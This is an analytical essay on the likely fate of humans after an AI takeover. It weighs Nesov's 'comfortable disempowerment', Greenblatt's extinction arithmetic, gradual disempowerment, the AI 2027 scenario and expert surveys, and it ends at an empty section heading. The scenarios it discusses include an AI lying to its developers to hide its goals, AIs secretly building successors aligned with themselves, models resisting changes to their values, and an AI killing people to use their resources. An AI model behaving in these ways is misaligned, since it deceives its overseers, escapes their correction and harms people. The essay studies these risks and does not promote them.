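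Nesov argues that species now die out mostly because saving them is expensive or hard to coordinate, and that farm animals suffer because people extract something from them. He thinks neither reason would apply to how a mature superintelligence treated people. It could do any work that people could do, so it would have no need to exploit them. Once its advantage was overwhelming, it could also keep people safe, and keep itself safe from them, with a small fraction of the resources it had set aside for them.

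Nesov accepts that none of this would help if the AIs gave human survival no weight. His argument relies on them having slight goodwill towards people, which might come from training on human writing or from attempts at alignment that only partly worked. He compares this to how humans would treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. If one already existed, most humans probably wouldn't let it die out or suffer when helping it took almost no effort or resources and carried no risk. If the AIs could prevent their own values from drifting, their goodwill would last.

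Nesov infers from these premises that people would live well as well as survive. A superintelligence could run short of matter, energy and the time to reach more of them, but never of medicine or skilled attention. If it kept people alive, it would have no reason to give them poor living conditions. It could even leave some problems unsolved so that people still had something to strive for. Nesov thinks people's decisions could remain their own under a superintelligence, just as they do under the laws of physics, which govern every atom in a person without coercing anyone.

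The limit on what people could have would be permanent. Nesov uses an estimate of about 4 billion reachable galaxies. If an AI gave humanity a billionth of them, people would have four galaxies with something like 400 billion stars, or nearly 50 stars for each person now alive. Humans would be richer than ever before but would have no say over the rest. The AI might instead give them a single star, about one part in 400 billion billion of the reachable stars.

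Having only a small share of resources might make no noticeable difference to people for millions of years. But a mind can only grow as large as its matter allows, so Nesov expects that no descendant of humans could ever catch up with the strongest AIs. When the stars have burned out and energy is running low, a small share would also mean shorter lives or fewer people.

In the comments under the essay, Nesov gives about a 20% chance to extinction, perhaps 2% to humanity getting a significant part of the universe, and maybe 1% to futures badly at odds with what people would want. That leaves roughly 77% for comfortable disempowerment. But by "the future of humanity" he means everything that descends from present civilisation, and he allows that a stingy AI might let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. By his definition, humanity's future would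 survive this, so some of that 77% could be futures in which everyone alive today has died.

One commenter objected that Nesov's outcome depends on "a very fragile equilibrium". People would die out, quickly or slowly, if the AI valued them slightly less than other uses for the same resources, and it would share real power with them if it valued them slightly more.

Whether this is right depends on how easily the AI's concern for people is satisfied. Suppose it has *N* galaxies and gives people *g* of them. If it has linear returns both on the galaxies in human hands and on its own, it will give people everything or nothing. A small change in its values could then flip the result. But suppose that both its concern for people and its other aims have diminishing returns, so that it tries to maximise

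ln(N − g) + w ln g

where *w* is the weight it gives to people. Its best choice is then

g = wN / (1 + w)

which is almost exactly *wN* when *w* is small. If *w* is one billionth and *N* is 4 billion, people get four galaxies. If the AI cares half as much, they get two and are still comfortable. If it cares a million times more, they get about 4 million galaxies, which is still only 0.1% of the total.

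This formula can't show that people would survive, because using a logarithm already assumes that the AI would never leave them with nothing. It does show that people could live comfortably without control under AIs with very different levels of goodwill, provided that a modest gift mostly satisfied the AI's concern for them. The commenter's objection is much stronger for an AI with linear returns.

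Another commenter cited Yudkowsky's point about ungenerous billionaires, but mentioned Jeff Bezos as a partial exception because he paid to raise Apollo rocket engines from the seabed for a museum. Nesov replied that there is a lot of philanthropy, and that humanity as a whole is a far more prominent cause than any one person. But beneficiaries don't choose what they receive, and we might receive storage space for a brain scan.

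### Minds in storage and minds remade

An AI might want humanity to survive but also want to use the Earth immediately. It could scan everyone's brain, use the planet, and run the copies or rebuild the people later. Nesov thinks this might be the way to preserve humanity that loses the AI the least, since he estimates that it loses a galaxy for every few years it waits.

A person in storage has no daily life. They might wake up somewhere pleasant, or never wake at all. A running upload could have as rich a life as anyone with a body, but whoever controlled the computer could pause it, copy it or edit its memories. The AI could easily revive stored people by running their scans or building them new bodies, but they could do nothing to make this happen. Soares is among those who consider stored scans plausible.

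People disagree about whether being reconstructed by a superintelligence would count as surviving. In a discussion of cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, Nesov argued that a superintelligence could reconstruct a mind even from a badly damaged frozen brain, because each connection between brain cells contains so many atoms that some trace of it would probably remain. A commenter replied that the reconstruction would be more like a twin, even if it had the same memories. The commenter cared about their own experience continuing, so better scanning wouldn't address the objection.

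An AI might also want something from people that they don't naturally provide. AI 2027 ends with bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like rooms, look at reports of what the AI is doing and excitedly approve of it, because their approval satisfies one of the AI's drives. They might be perfectly happy, and none of them would try to reverse the change, because the AI would have removed any wish to.

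Soares thinks a misaligned AI that kept anything like humans would probably warp them in this kind of way, whereas Nesov includes such warping in his 1%.

### Suffering on a large scale

Some outcomes would be worse than death. An AI might make people suffer on purpose, out of cruelty or to pressure someone who cared about them. It might also cause suffering incidentally, as factory farms do. Daily life could consist of forced labour or experiments, and the victims might be unable to die.

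Nesov replies to the comparison with farming that a superintelligence would have nothing to gain from human bodies or work. This is persuasive for an AI that can already build anything it wants, but less so for one that can't yet. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI is strong enough to control people but still benefits from their labour or fears their resistance. An AI in that zone might treat people brutally, then lose interest in them once it had better machines. Bales adds that the zone might not exist, because any AI able to control humanity might already be too capable to need people.

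Besides labour, an AI might use people for research. It might want to study how minds respond to pain or how evolved creatures behave under threat. With brain scans, it could run the same person through an experiment a million times. Nesov thinks large-scale suffering is unlikely, and the general argument that humans would be useless to a superintelligence supports his view. But that argument doesn't rule out research, since an AI that knew almost everything else might still find minds worth studying.

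### Losing control without a coup

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it by force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and the soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology has to keep enough followers alive to spread it.

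If AI could do all of this work, those limits on bad behaviour would disappear. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't, and governments would face the same pressure from rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might be similar.

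Trying to fix one part of the problem could make another worse. If a government supported everyone who had lost their job, people would depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them. Each AI might follow its instructions, and people might agree to almost every step, so the process wouldn't resemble a takeover until people tried to change course and couldn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people become richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Suppose people and AIs each start with half the world's wealth, and people's wealth grows by 5% a year while the AIs' wealth doubles every year. After ten years, people are 63% richer but own only 0.16% of the total. Human culture might also flourish, much as many Indigenous artists in North America now have better tools and larger audiences although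 their peoples have little power in modern states.

In the absolute kind, people can't meet their basic needs. AIs outbid them for land and energy, and companies stop maintaining supply chains that serve only humans. Because cognitive work would be cheap and land scarce, people might have endless entertainment and medicine to treat any mood but too little food. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could plausibly lead to extinction.

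Losing control gradually may be no gentler for humans than a coup. Nesov's scenario, in which humans live comfortably, depends on AIs that can coordinate and choose to set resources aside for them. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, many AIs might be mildly fond of people, but competition would prevent any of them from being generous.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out resistance. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing may strike, vote for bans or riot, which could slow or reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that AI-run policing could stop protests before they had any effect. Jedlička is right that a smooth loss of control looks unlikely. But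 conflict doesn't make the scenario safer, because a violent struggle over AI could end in human control or in a more lethal takeover.

Nesov describes another slow route, in which early AIs delay stronger ones. The first AIs that could carry on research without people would face an alignment problem of their own, because a superintelligence might not share their values either. If the problem was hard, they might push for a pause in development, and by then society might have given them enough influence to enforce it, perhaps for decades. The superintelligence that followed would be more likely to share the values of these early AIs, which would have learned from human writing.

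The commenter who called Nesov's outcome fragile doubts this too, and sees no reason for an AI to prefer its present values to those of a smarter successor. The larger models that Mazeika and colleagues tested did tend to resist changes to their values, which is some evidence for Nesov's view. But if the early AIs found it easy to align a successor with themselves, they would have no reason to wait. In AI 2027, for example, an AI called Agent-4 helps to build a stronger one that secretly shares its goals.

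Humans might keep a real share of power if there were several AIs and none could dominate the rest. Bales points out that an AI that used force would risk retaliation, and that people could ally with some AIs against others. Trade might then be the safer way for an AI to get what it wanted. Even AIs that cared nothing for people might leave them the Earth if people had weapons that could survive a first strike. Some people who doubt that any AI will overthrow governments expect misaligned AIs to seek legal rights, earn money and buy what they want.

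Life in such a world could look a lot like life now, with AIs as employers, neighbours and lenders. People could still improve their position because they would have something to bargain with, but keeping that position would be harder. If the AIs' economy kept doubling while the human one didn't, the balance of power could disappear within a decade or two, and people might no longer be able to build any weapon that would deter the AIs.

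### The two endings of AI 2027

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In late 2027 OpenBrain's researchers discover that their best AI has been lying to them about work that might expose its real goals. The story then splits, depending on whether the company carries on or slows down.

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and its next AI becomes a trusted adviser to officials. The AI also runs new industrial zones that produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to a successor that is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves the two AIs. People live on a luxurious basic income, with cures for most diseases, and they trust the AI more with each week that passes without trouble. In mid-2030 the AI decides people are in the way of its factories. It kills almost everyone with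 biological weapons and scans the victims' brains for "future study or revival".

The race ending passes through several of the outcomes above. People first live comfortably without control, then are reduced to a remnant, and finally exist only as scans in a memory bank. During the comfortable period, they could not tell from their daily lives that it would last only months, because someone living in Nesov's permanent version would see the same abundance and the same polite machines.

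In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, outside researchers help OpenBrain build an AI whose reasoning people can monitor. It obeys a committee of company leaders and officials, who use it mostly well. China's AI is still misaligned, but it is weaker, so the American AI offers it resources in deep space in return for cooperation. Humanity keeps most of its future, but the committee makes the decisions and everyone else has to hope that the committee stays benevolent.

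Kokotajlo and Lifland said at publication that the scenario's timing was roughly the single most likely one, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. By August, they had moved their forecasts slightly earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they and Brendan Halstead estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, AI that could replace OpenBrain's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. They also listed predictions that had not come true, including that China would merge its AI projects and that public attention to AI would rise, as measured by a survey they had chosen.

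In July 2026 the team published a proposal for avoiding a race. It calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade (Axios, *First look*, 2026). According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the team gives the plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does.

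These revisions concern when superintelligence arrives and how governments might respond, so they aren't evidence about whether an AI in the situation the race ending describes would kill people. A scenario can show how each step toward an outcome could follow from the one before, which helps answer someone who says the outcome is impossible, but it doesn't show that the outcome is likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has only about an 11% chance.

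A small change in the AI's motives would also change the race ending of AI 2027. The AI already scans people's brains in that ending. If it cared a little more about people, it might run the scans in a pleasant virtual world or leave a region of Earth alone, and the first thirty months of the story could stay the same. Both versions are coherent, so choosing between them requires evidence about what the AI would want. Jedlička adds that expectations can change events, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. People who take AI 2027 seriously might likewise slow the race down, or speed it up for fear of losing.

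### How bad survival without control would be

Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that people might suffer. *Domination* means AI has illegitimate power over what they do. *Incapacitation* means they can't build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and some sense of purpose. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity has no influence over where civilisation goes. Someone on Nesov's sliver of the universe would suffer almost no incapacitation but complete disenfranchisement. A human in something like a factory farm would suffer all three.

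In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) find it especially plausible that an AI takeover would be catastrophic if it led to humans losing control over the future, losing the capacity to flourish, or going extinct. Bales is less sure that losing control alone is so bad. He imagines that humans keep most of Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the galaxy. He leaves open whether this would count as disempowerment, because that partly depends on whether the AIs' civilisation would be morally good and whether morality demands that we use as many resources as possible for good ends. He adds that if AIs with moral status already existed in vast numbers, it might be fair for them to have most of the power, but it wouldn't follow that we should create them.

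On Bales's view of domination, even a comfortable life under a misaligned AI could be worse than it feels. He gives the example of a basketball coach who has a lot of power over the players but uses it for their benefit and with their consent. A misaligned AI might make people happy for its own reasons, without their consent. Bales would still call this domination, though he would weigh its harm against the benefits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites an article in which Morgan Luck argues that domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. But a misaligned AI might be friendly only for as long as that suited its other goals.

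People who care mainly about those now alive would see a huge difference between extinction and living comfortably without control. Most people today have almost no say over the course of civilisation, so a peaceful takeover that cured their diseases might leave them better off. The two outcomes are nearly the same for people who care mainly about humanity's long-term potential, because a humanity confined to four of the 4 billion galaxies within reach would lose 99.9999999% of what it could have had.

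The two groups would choose differently between guaranteed comfort without control and a coin toss between full human control and extinction. The first group would take the comfort, while the second would take the coin toss because they value a 50% chance of having the whole universe far more than a guaranteed tiny share of it.

Nesov thinks more people should take the loss of the long-term future seriously. Even if humanity waited 1,000 years to build superintelligence, it might keep vastly more of that future than AIs would leave it if it built superintelligence now. He says the best remaining argument for haste is that AI could extend the lives of people alive today. But few people choose cryonics, which also offers them a chance at longer life, and he takes this as a sign that most don't really hold that view. The inference is weak because many people doubt that cryonics works.

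Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, questions whether a universe run by AIs would be such a loss. If AIs could be conscious and have interests, a civilisation of trillions of them might contain enormous value. On that view, human extinction caused by AI would be more like one generation replacing another than like an asteroid ending all complex life. Barnett still thinks it would be terrible for the people who died.

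Critics reply that nobody has shown that AIs would have experiences or fill the universe with anything valuable. Barnett answers that AIs might just as well create more value than humans would, and that preferring human values needs a better defence than our being human. Neither side can settle this with present evidence. But extinction is irreversible, and people who wait can still decide later to create AI successors.

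| Outcome | If people now alive matter most | If humanity's long-term future matters most | If AI lives matter as much as human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and AIs flourish | Complete loss | Complete loss | Possibly a small loss |
| Everyone dies and the AIs feel nothing | Complete loss | Complete loss | Complete loss |
| Everyone dies and AI later restarts humanity on a sliver | Complete loss | Nearly complete loss | Depends on the AIs |
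| People live comfortably on a sliver | Little loss, possibly a gain | Nearly complete loss | Depends on the AIs |
| AI makes vast numbers of people suffer | Worse than death | Worse than extinction | Very bad, even if the AIs flourish |

The three views differ most on a future in which humans live comfortably without control. Someone with Barnett's view could regard it as close to the best future available if the AIs also flourish, because nobody has to die for it. Someone who hoped humanity would shape the universe could regard the same future as nearly as bad as extinction.

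## What experts and forecasters estimate

Some of the people who debate these outcomes have estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction, either overall or assuming that AI has already taken over. The same person can give very different numbers for the two. In the comments under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that ends in extinction, compared with 25% if a takeover is assumed.

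### How Greenblatt gets to one in four

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt adds up the probabilities of three ways everyone could die. He calls the subject very speculative and the notes low-effort, but he shows enough of his working for others to check it.

The largest is industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared slightly or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, but lowers this to 15% because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that the AIs have no motive or too weak a one. After a small reduction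 for AIs that don't want to expand fast, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The AIs might also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone. Finally, he gives the takeover itself a 5% chance of killing everyone. The total is:

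P(extinction, if takeover) ≈ 15% + 4% + 5% = 24%

He rounds this to 25%. Because the 5% applies only if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, simple addition overstates the total, but by less than one percentage point.

In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects an average of about 35% of people to die. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

That is about 4.2 billion of the 8.3 billion people now alive. Greenblatt's estimate averages over very different outcomes, so it isn't a prediction that an AI would kill half of humanity and stop.

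His numbers have changed over time. In 2023, in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a takeover a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone, which made extinction about 33% likely after a takeover. He later lowered the chance that more than 99% of people would die to perhaps 20%. His 2025 figure for literal extinction is higher than that, even though extinction is the more extreme outcome. Changes this large suggest that we shouldn't read much into a difference between, say, 20% and 30%.

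### Changing one input

Greenblatt's answer depends heavily on the 85%. One reader of his notes put the chance that AIs would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader assigned about 1% to a preference left over from training, another 1% to acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens, so very little of the estimate comes from AIs being kind.

If we keep Greenblatt's other inputs and let *s* be the chance of at least a small motive, the chance that no motive saves people is 1 − 0.85*s*. This is 28% with Greenblatt's figure for *s* and 87–92% with the reader's.

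It is less clear how many of those cases end in extinction. Greenblatt estimates that industrial expansion kills everyone in 15 of the 28 percentage points, or 54%. If the same proportion applies to the reader's figure, the chance of extinction by industrial expansion is 47–49%. Adding 4% and 5% for the other two causes brings the total chance of extinction to 56–58%.

But Greenblatt also says that everyone would die if AIs held all power and had no motive to keep people alive. By his figures, the chance that they would have no such motive is 15%, the same as his estimate for extinction by industrial expansion. If everyone dies whenever AIs have no such motive, then with the reader's figure, extinction is 85–90% likely before adding the other causes, which could add only a few percentage points.

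| Chance of at least a small motive | Assumption about extinction | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | Greenblatt's own figures | About 25% | About 50% |
| 10–15% (the reader) | Industrial expansion kills everyone in 54% of the cases where no motive saves people | 56–58% | 71–73% |
| 10–15% (the reader) | Everyone dies whenever there is no motive | At least 85–90% | At least 90–94% |

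Both recalculations keep the average death toll at 35% in cases where some people survive. They can't keep the 30% chance of a large motive, because the reader gives only a 10–15% chance to any motive at all. Without the large motive, the chance that a small motive fails would go back up to 20%, but this changes the probability of extinction by less than one percentage point.

Extinction becomes more likely than not if the chance that an AI has a small motive to spare humans falls below about 28% on the first assumption, or 59% on the second. Christiano could see the chance that an AI cares a little falling to 50%, which would make extinction about 40% likely on the first assumption and 59% on the second. To be almost certain of extinction, a person has to make the second assumption and think that any motive to spare humans, including the hope of selling them to aliens, is very unlikely.

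### Other estimates of the death toll

Christiano estimates about a 50% chance that billions of people would die after a takeover, which is not equivalent to Greenblatt's expectation that half of humanity would die. "Billions" could mean two billion people or everyone. If two billion died in half of all takeovers and nobody died in the rest, expected deaths would be 12% of humanity. Christiano's estimate is also consistent with a chance of extinction anywhere from zero to about 50%.

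One reply to Greenblatt's notes estimates much higher expected fatalities after a takeover, at around 89%. Its author expects either very few deaths or nearly total extinction, with little in between, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. The author compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the people on board.

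The author's forecast has three parts: a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% follows if the first two parts are the takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second:

(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) = 33 / 37 ≈ 89%

On this reading, every takeover kills at least 1% of people. But Nesov expects a takeover that kills fewer, and much of the dispute is about that possibility. If ten of the 63 percentage points were takeovers in which nobody died, expected fatalities given a takeover would fall to 33 / 47, or about 70%. The 29% also includes cases with survivors, so the forecast has no separate figure for extinction. The airliner comparison is a reason to expect few outcomes in the middle, but it doesn't show which extreme is more likely.

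Soares thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, but unlike Greenblatt, he has not broken that judgement into parts. In the discussion under his 2023 post, he said that every plausible future he saw for humanity involved something he would count "pretty squarely" as death. Because his definition of survival is stricter than Greenblatt's, he would report a higher chance of extinction even if they both expected the same events.

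### The chance that AI kills everyone at all

Far more people have estimated the overall danger from AI, but most of them were answering a question about something broader than extinction.

The largest survey, which Katja Grace led in 2023, reached 2,778 AI researchers. Her team asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Grace repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

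In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees a similar question, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare and distant events, instead asks a standing panel of experts about deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the institute's survey of May and June 2026, which defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it.

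Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called a godfather of deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years was "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports this estimate alongside figures from Hubinger and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also quotes Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist.

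| Who answered | Outcome they estimated | Answer | Extinction alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | No |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | No |
| Forecasting panel's experts, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | No |
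| Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% | No |
| Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% | No |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | About 10% | Yes |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% | Yes |

The first two rows don't show whether people would survive a takeover. Two researchers could both answer 16% for bad outcomes, even if one gave extinction a 4% chance and the other gave it 15%. One of the safety leaders wrote that extinction was less than 10% likely, but that there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another refused to count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were around.

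People citing the results can easily lose this distinction. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, write that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, citing the 2023 survey among other sources. They also report that 38% of its respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI that outperforms humans at everything would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome. Extinction was only an example of such an outcome.

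A person's "probability of doom" can depend heavily on whether "doom" includes disempowerment. *Quick polls on AGI doom* reports that in a small online poll in December 2025, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Twelve people then estimated the chance that human-level AI would cause mass loss of life, and the median was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%. Someone who gave both median estimates could therefore report a probability of doom of 15% or 30%, depending on whether they counted disempowerment. One respondent put disempowerment without mass loss of life at 60% and mass loss of life much lower, so that person's probability of doom depended almost entirely on the definition.

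Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is hard to reconcile with some of the others. If only a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, as Greenblatt thinks, the chance of a takeover in that time would have to be more than 40%, unless AI kills everyone by some other route. The forecasting panel's median expert is much less worried, giving only a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

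Much of the variation comes from who is answering. Most people at the February 2026 summit already thought these risks deserved their attention, and one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the organisers' outlook. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave an average of 50.5% on a slightly reworded version of the researchers' question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the audience's average and the researchers' largely to who chose to attend.

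AI models don't provide an independent estimate either. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' had, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what humans have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for the chance of extinction may therefore get a figure that suggests experts agree when they don't, and that comes from a question about more than extinction.

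### Catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

For the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future) to forecast mass death and extinction separately. Over several months they made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts for 2100. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe shows roughly how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction.

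| Group | AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts who best predicted others' forecasts | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |
| Superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |

The experts' 25% matches Greenblatt's estimate only by coincidence. His estimate assumes a takeover, which might kill nobody, while the tournament's ratio assumes an event that has already killed more than a tenth of humanity. The closest figure in his notes is for industrial expansion, which he gives a 25% chance of killing a large share of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. That implies a 60% chance of extinction if industrial expansion kills a large share of people, more than twice the experts' ratio.

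The ratios are also rough. Each one divides the median chance of extinction by the median chance of catastrophe, so it isn't necessarily the ratio any one forecaster believed. The catastrophes include people using AI as a weapon, without an AI takeover. The tournament also counted an outcome with 4,000 survivors as extinction, so the ratios for literal extinction would be even lower.

In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%, even assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. Their low estimates therefore didn't come only from doubts that advanced AI would arrive. Some teams had argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that AI would have little reason to spend effort killing them.

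The institute's 2026 report gives no figure for extinction. In the experts' older estimates, the chance of extinction was 25% of the chance of catastrophe. If that ratio still held, the panel's 10% chance of catastrophe under rapid progress would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction by 2100. But the ratio is four years old and came from people other than the panel.

### Where opinions part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where arguments about AI risk diverge. They used language models to break down what guests said on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

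On existential risk, the models compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones to identify root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of these roots, forecasts 25.7%, and values 11.1%. Present facts made up 19%, about half their share of the premises. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

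Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers can shape and control, while pessimists see a process whose abilities and failures its makers can't foresee.

These results apply mainly to the earlier steps of the argument. The main optimistic arguments in the study are that superintelligence isn't close and that AI won't have dangerous drives because people design it. Neither is an argument that AI would take over and then spare people. Definitions account for only about 4% of the root disagreements on the podcast, but they matter much more in the disagreement between Soares and Greenblatt. The sample includes only guests of one podcast, who may not say everything they think.

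If most of the disagreement is about causes and forecasts, evidence should in principle reduce it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that discussion alone did not materially change either side's views during the four months of the 2022 tournament, although the organisers offered incentives for sharing good arguments.

### What the numbers are worth

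Hinton has called estimates like his own "a wild guess". Weather forecasters can test their accuracy by checking whether it rains on 30% of the days when they predicted a 30% chance. Estimates of extinction from AI can't be tested this way, because no AI takeover has happened and nobody would be alive to check the predictions if humanity went extinct.

The best available way to check long-run forecasts is to see whether people who predict nearer events well agree about the distant ones. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers. Forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk, so the record so far doesn't show whether the worried or the unworried forecasters deserve more trust.

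Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts gave an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Progress has also been fast relative to the forecasts of the institute's current panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours. This is a reason to distrust low estimates that rely on slow progress, but forecasters who misjudged the speed of AI could still be right about what it would do with power.

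Pessimists have had some success with short-term predictions too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research in 2025 were mostly accurate. These forecasts tested their judgement of what AI can do, not of whether it would kill everyone.

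For dates after 2030, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, because the actual outcomes would take too long to learn. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction, as the table above shows. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

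The format of a question can affect estimates even more than who answers it. In an experiment discussed in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, but the tournament hadn't tested that.

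Greenblatt's calculation is useful even without a track record because it can reveal inconsistent views. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the AIs would have a small motive to spare people, and accepts Greenblatt's other figures. People would then survive industrial expansion in at least 51% of takeovers, and the other two causes could add at most 9 percentage points to the chance of extinction. That person can't consistently put the chance of extinction after a takeover above about 58%.

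## What depends on saying "everyone dies" rather than "humans lose control"

Someone who thinks an AI takeover would have a one-in-four chance of causing extinction has ample reason to prevent it, as does someone who thinks extinction would be nearly certain. Campaigners might therefore wonder whether it matters which of them is right, or whether "everyone dies" is accurate enough.

### Is the slogan misleading?

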